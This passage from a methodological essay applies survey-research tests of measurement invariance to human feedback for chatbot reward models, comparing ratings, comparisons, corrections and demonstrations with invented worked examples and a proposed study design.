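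Correlations between methods are less precise than in a full design with the same number of people, because only a third of the annotators provide information about any given pair. A version with two groups is even cheaper, but if one group uses comparisons and ratings and the other uses ratings and edits, nobody supplies both comparisons and edits. The estimated relationship between those two methods then depends on the model's assumptions, including assumptions about the biases the two methods share.

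## Testing whether feedback types share one measurement model

Correlations show how closely two feedback types agree, but not how they differ. If a person's ratings and comparisons have a corrected correlation of 0.8, the person may be giving extra credit for length when rating, or for a lively tone when comparing. To find the source of the difference, researchers can test for measurement invariance, which means that both types turn the same latent value into responses by the same rule. In this test, they treat each feedback type as they would a group of people.

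### From groups of people to survey methods

Suppose young and old people fill in a questionnaire about loneliness. A standard model gives each question its own equation:

answer = intercept + loading × loneliness + random error

Researchers then check how much of each equation the two groups share. Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans (2015) describe three levels of invariance in *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys*. Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same trait in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so a given rise in loneliness changes the answer to each question by the same amount in both groups. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, so equally lonely people give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

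Each level of invariance permits more comparisons than the one before. Zavala-Rojas, Keles and Schwarz (2026), in *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data across Face-to-face and Video Interview Modes*, explain that metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships, such as whether loneliness goes with poor health. Comparing the groups' average scores requires scalar invariance. If the intercept of one question is half a point higher for older people, they will seem lonelier on that question than equally lonely young people.

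A question shows differential item functioning if people with the same level of the trait answer it differently depending on their group. Wallin and Huang (2026) distinguish two kinds in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*. Uniform differential item functioning shifts the question's intercept, so the gap between groups is the same at every level of the trait. Non-uniform differential item functioning changes the question's loading, so the gap varies with the level of the trait.

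Bias that affects every question is much harder to find. If older people score half a point higher on all the questions, they may be lonelier, or all the questions may be biased. Wallin and Huang show that it is impossible to tell which from the data without either anchors (questions known to work the same way in both groups) or an assumption that only a few questions are biased.

Survey researchers have also run these tests across methods, because many surveys now collect some answers online and others by interview. Hox and colleagues tested 14 scales from a Dutch survey about family life, in which 55% of the data came from the web, 27% from telephone calls and 18% from face-to-face interviews. Only one scale reached full scalar invariance at first, but three did after the researchers corrected for people's age, sex, education and earlier answers. Older and less educated people were more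 likely to have been interviewed, so some of the apparent effect of the method came from differences between people.

A scale can also clearly fail a statistical test of invariance when the differences are trivial in practice. A housework scale reached only configural invariance, yet its loadings under any two methods correlated above 0.99. Other failures are substantial. In *Internal consistency and measurement equivalence of the cannabis screening questions*, one question asked how often people had failed to do what was normally expected of them because of cannabis. Its loading was 0.24 in a face-to-face paper version and 0.67 online, but the 0.24 estimate is imprecise because only 150 people used the paper version.

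The result can also depend on the topic. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues compared face-to-face with video interviews in six countries. Questions about trust in other people reached metric invariance in all six, but questions about immigration did so in only three. The researchers suspect that people feel more pressure to give acceptable answers about immigration when the interviewer is in the room. Two feedback types could likewise share a measurement model for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

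With feedback, researchers measure answers instead of people, and the feedback types take the place of the groups:

| Level | Across groups of people | Across feedback types |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same trait | The same qualities of an answer affect both types |
| Metric | Each question has the same loading | Each quality has the same relative weight in both types |
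| Scalar | Each question also has the same intercept | The same answers are good enough under both types |

Differential item functioning then means that some kinds of answers, such as long ones, do better under one feedback type than another, even though the person values them equally under both.

### One model for ratings and comparisons

*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) combines comparisons and ratings from perception experiments in one model, and allows the two to differ in accuracy. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses a similar model to pick the best few of many candidates, such as job applicants or language models. In this model, a comparison depends on the difference between two candidates' values, and a thumbs-up depends on the difference between one candidate's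 value and a threshold. Goldberger and Rudi cite evidence that such a model fits human data well. That is encouraging, but a model can fit well overall and still miss a bias towards long answers.

A stricter test gives each feedback type its own weight on length. Let v be an answer's latent value and x its length, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_C × [(v_A − v_B) + w_C × (x_A − x_B)])

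P(A's rating is k or lower) = σ(τ_k − β_R × [v_A + w_R × x_A])

The subscripts C and R stand for comparisons and ratings. Each feedback type has its own rationality coefficient β and its own extra weight w on length. The thresholds τ are the boundaries between adjacent scores.

The second line is an ordered logit model. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use this kind of model for graded comparisons such as "slightly better", and learn the thresholds from the data instead of setting them by hand. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a version that also handles ties, which a person declares when the difference between two options falls between two thresholds. This would help with data like those of Bansal and colleagues, where most of the disagreement came from pairs that tied under only one method. If the only difference is that one method's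 thresholds are farther apart, such pairs are not evidence that the methods measure different values.

Some of these quantities have no unique value. As Goldberger and Rudi point out, doubling all the values and halving both βs leaves every prediction unchanged, so a researcher has to fix one of them, for example by setting β_C to 1. Raising both length weights by 1 and lowering each answer's value by its length also changes no predictions, so the data can determine only the difference between w_R and w_C. To test whether the weights differ, the researcher fits the model once with separate weights and once with equal weights, then checks whether the equal-weight model fits worse by more than chance would explain.

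In the invented example below, A and B are short answers, and C and D are one unit longer. People compare each pair 100 times and rate each answer 100 times as acceptable or unacceptable.

| Result | Observed | Fitted with separate weights | Fitted with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| D preferred to C | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| C preferred to A | 50% | 50% | 56% |
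| D preferred to B | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| D preferred to A | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| B preferred to C | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| A rated acceptable | 27% | 27% | 33% |
| B rated acceptable | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| C rated acceptable | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| D rated acceptable | 73% | 73% | 67% |

With separate weights, the model reproduces all ten percentages. One unit of length raises ratings as much as the difference in value between A and B does, but has no such effect on comparisons. With equal weights, the model can't reproduce all the percentages, because people find A and C equally good when they compare them but rate C acceptable far more often, and no single pair of values fits both results.

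The usual test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which here is 17.6. If the true weights were equal, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the researcher can reject equal weights. This assumes that all 1,000 judgements are independent. A real analysis would have to allow for many judgements coming from the same person. It should also include other features, such as the amount of detail, because the apparent effect of length may be due to them.

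The model should also give each annotator their own thresholds. Goldberger and Rudi use common thresholds and treat uncertainty about them as random error, which is a reasonable simplification for picking the best few candidates. In a test of invariance, common thresholds would make ratings look noisier than they are whenever some annotators are more lenient than others.

### Noise and the absolute level

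Separate βs allow one feedback type to be noisier than the other. Suppose ratings gave no extra weight to length but had half the β of comparisons. People would then rate A and C acceptable 44% of the time, and B and D 56% of the time. The equal-weights model fits these figures exactly. In the original example, though, if A and C have the same value, no choice of β can produce the gap of 23 percentage points between them, because β multiplies a difference of zero.

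Scalar invariance is harder to test because comparisons cancel any constant. Goldberger and Rudi note that only ratings show how good the options are on average. They can ignore this average because it doesn't change which few candidates are best. It often matters to a chatbot's developer, though, because a chatbot should sometimes ask for more information or decline to answer when even its best answer is not good enough.

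An anchor makes part of the test possible. After each comparison, annotators could also say whether each answer is acceptable. If they judge an answer differently than when they see it alone, their threshold for acceptability has moved. Hsee's experiments give reason to expect this, because people judged the same dictionary differently when they saw another one beside it. Researchers could also ask a person to compare other answers with one that the person has called barely acceptable. The person should usually prefer any answer they rate as clearly acceptable.

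### Predicting one feedback type from another

Demonstrations and corrections are easier to test by cross-prediction than with the joint model because they create new text. A researcher trains a reward model on one feedback type and checks how well it predicts another.

Random error limits this prediction too, so the researcher also needs to know how consistent each type of feedback is. In an invented example, two reward models trained on separate halves of a person's ratings give scores that correlate at 0.80 on new answers, and two trained on halves of the same person's comparisons correlate at 0.70. If both types measured the same thing, a ratings model and a comparisons model should correlate at about √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.75. If they actually correlate at 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, and random error cannot explain why it is below 1. The halves should come from different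 days, so that a passing mood doesn't affect both.

Testing whether a reward model predicts a person's demonstrations requires other text for comparison. A second person's demonstration for the same prompt is better than a chatbot's answer, because a reward model could score the first person's text above the chatbot's simply by recognising human writing. Suppose Ana and Ben each write an answer and also compare other answers. A reward model trained on Ana's comparisons scores Ana's text 5 and Ben's text 3, while a model trained on Ben's comparisons scores both texts 4. If Ana simply wrote better, that would help Ana's text under both models, so the difference between the two gaps (2 points against 0) is evidence that Ana's comparisons and writing share something specific to Ana. If this holds for people in general, the average difference across many pairs should be above zero.

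For corrections, the model should rank the edited text above both the original and somebody else's edit of the same original. The second comparison matters because most edits that fix obvious mistakes will please everyone.

Cross-prediction can fail in one direction but succeed in the other. The theoretical results imply that demonstrations reveal little about behaviour a skilled person would never show, so a model trained on them may do badly on comparisons between two poor answers. If a model trained on comparisons still predicts demonstrations well, the failure is more likely due to the demonstrations' narrow coverage than to a conflict of values. Skalse and colleagues suggest that collecting data in several environments could reduce this ambiguity. For chatbots, that would mean collecting feedback on very different kinds of prompts and answers.

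### When people look irrational

A poor fit can also reveal that the reward model lacks something people care about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has a robot estimate β together with the reward. If people seem to choose almost at random (a low β) under every reward the robot can represent, the problem is probably the set of rewards rather than the people.

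Twelve people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people steered the arm away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights and a high β. In a simulated demonstration, the aim was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the robot's features. Although the demonstration was perfect, the robot estimated a very low β and found no reward clearly more probable than the others.

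For corrections, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features known to the robot:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of directions the arm can move in, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. If someone pushes straight down to bring the cup closer to the table, u and u* are almost the same and β is high. If someone twists the arm to keep the cup upright, the robot detects only a small side effect on the cup's height, which a much gentler push could have produced, so β is low. A robot with a fixed β wrongly interpreted such corrections as being about the table and began to move erratically, while a robot that estimated β largely ignored them.

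A low β can still mean that a person is tired or clumsy. A retest can check this because it measures a person's consistency without a reward model. Suppose someone repeats 90% of their choices a week later, which implies they make their usual choice about 95% of the time. If the best reward a developer can find predicts only 65% of these choices, inconsistency cannot explain the poor fit. Similarly, if one reward explains a person's comparisons well and another explains their edits well, but no single reward explains both, the two feedback types are probably measuring different things.

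Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which the robot may explain behaviour fairly well with the wrong features and treat the remainder as slight noise. This is more likely when the robot can represent many rewards. Reward models for text are extremely flexible, so they will usually fit some pattern in their training data. Researchers should therefore estimate the apparent β of these models from feedback they were not trained on.

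### A minimal study

The following design, whose numbers are only illustrative, would be enough for a first test of all four feedback types.

Sixty people work with 20 prompts. Each prompt has four answers that combine high or low helpfulness with high or low politeness, and the researchers vary length separately. Every person completes four sessions a week apart:

| Session | Work for each person |
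|---|---|
| Ratings | 80 answers, scored once for helpfulness and once for politeness |
| Comparisons | 60 pairs, judged once for each trait |
| Corrections | 20 answers, half edited to be more helpful and half to be more polite |
| Demonstrations | 10 answers, half written to be as helpful as possible and half to be as polite as possible |

People complete the sessions in random order, so about a quarter of them start with each feedback type. This matters most for demonstrations, because people who have already seen the chatbot's answers may imitate them. In a fifth session, people repeat a quarter of each task to measure reliability. They also do a few tasks in which they follow a list of points, as in the calibration by Ghosal and colleagues, to show how accurately they use each method. In the rating and comparison sessions, people also say whether some of the answers are acceptable.

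For each trait, the ratings and comparisons add up to 8,400 judgements. If the four-answer example is a fair guide, detecting a difference of 1 in the length weights four times out of five would take about 450 judgements, but detecting a difference of 0.25 would take about 7,000. The number needed is probably higher because each person supplies 140 of these judgements. Researchers should therefore report the size of any difference in weights with a margin of error, and decide beforehand what size would matter. Otherwise they might treat a trivial difference as a failure of invariance, or treat a small study that finds no difference as evidence for invariance.

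Different results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Two types disagree no more than repeated judgements of one type do | Random error |
| Equal weights fit, but the βs differ | One type is noisier |
| The order of answers agrees, but people accept different ones | The threshold depends on the method |
| Length or tone has different weights in different types | Method variance |
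| People rate other answers above their own demonstrations | Lack of skill or time |
| Demonstrations resemble the chatbot's answers only when people have seen those answers first | Copying |
| Types agree, but scores for helpfulness and politeness rise and fall together | A general impression that affects both traits |

These explanations can overlap, since someone may write badly and also favour long answers in ratings. Each result should therefore lead to a more specific experiment. If length seems to have different weights in ratings and comparisons, for instance, researchers could pad randomly chosen answers and check whether their ratings rise more than their win rates.

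### What to do after a failed test

In the four-answer example, the failed test shows that ratings give more weight to length than comparisons do, but not which weight is right. Comparisons may undervalue useful detail, or ratings may reward padding. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues recommend leaving out the video interviews where invariance fails, but they take face-to-face interviews as the benchmark, and chatbot developers have no such benchmark for feedback.

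A developer can still use what the two types share. Survey researchers call it partial invariance when only some loadings or intercepts differ. If only the weight on length differs, one model can learn a separate length weight for each type and learn the other weights from both.

When two learned rewards conflict more broadly, multiplying their probabilities is risky. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Alice may be trying to impress her friends, or may want to eat well and give in to temptation. Suppose a robot can also make pasta, and two learning methods reach the following invented conclusions about which food Alice really wants:

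| Evidence | Toast | Cake | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice says | 94.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| What Alice eats | 0.1% | 94.9% | 5.0% |
| Both, multiplied and rescaled to add up to 100% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 56.8% |

Pasta ends up with the highest probability, although neither method put it above 5%. Multiplying the probabilities would be correct if both methods' assumptions about Alice were right. Since the methods give conflicting answers, each with near certainty, at least one probably rests on a bad assumption.

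Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend becoming less certain instead. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, first simulates behaviour that follows one reward some of the time and the other the rest of the time. It then finds a single reward that would explain this mixture, and repeats this with different proportions. This produces a range of rewards that lead to behaviour between that of the two originals. The researchers prove that following any reward in this range gives a true return at least as good as following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest because both originals may be poor.

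A robot with this uncertainty can choose actions that keep its options open. In a small simulated kitchen, flour could become pasta or dough, and dough could become cake or toast. With one reward for cake and another for toast, the robot ideally made dough and then stopped, since dough was useful for both. Sometimes it did nothing. If the robot must also allow for both sources being wrong about cake and toast, it should leave the flour alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only this simple environment and left for future work experiments in which the robot asks people questions.

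For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to keep separate models for ratings and comparisons, prefer answers that do well under both, and ask people about cases where the models disagree. This takes more work than averaging the scores, but averaging would set the weight on length halfway between the two feedback types without anyone deciding that it should be there.

### Biases that every feedback type shares

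These tests can miss a bias that the feedback types share. Suppose people give length an extra weight of 1 in both ratings and comparisons, beyond what it is worth to them. The joint model fits equally well if both extra weights are 0 and longer answers are worth more. The estimated weights are therefore equal, and the feedback types pass the test. Cross-prediction also succeeds, because a reward model that learns the bias from one type will predict it in the other. People even look more rational, since a reward that includes the bias explains their choices well.

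Combining sources doesn't remove a bias they share. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has a problem when the two rewards it combines agree on something undesirable, because it treats agreement as a reason for confidence. Measuring a second trait also won't reveal a bias that affects only one trait, such as judging harm by how alarming a request sounds. An annotator with this bias could show it in ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

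Finding such a bias requires evidence from outside the feedback, like the fact-checking by Hosking and colleagues. For harm, experts could work out what each request would make possible, and researchers could then check whether annotators' judgements depend on those consequences or on the request's wording. This is feasible for traits with consequences that experts can check, but much harder for how much someone values warmth or brevity.
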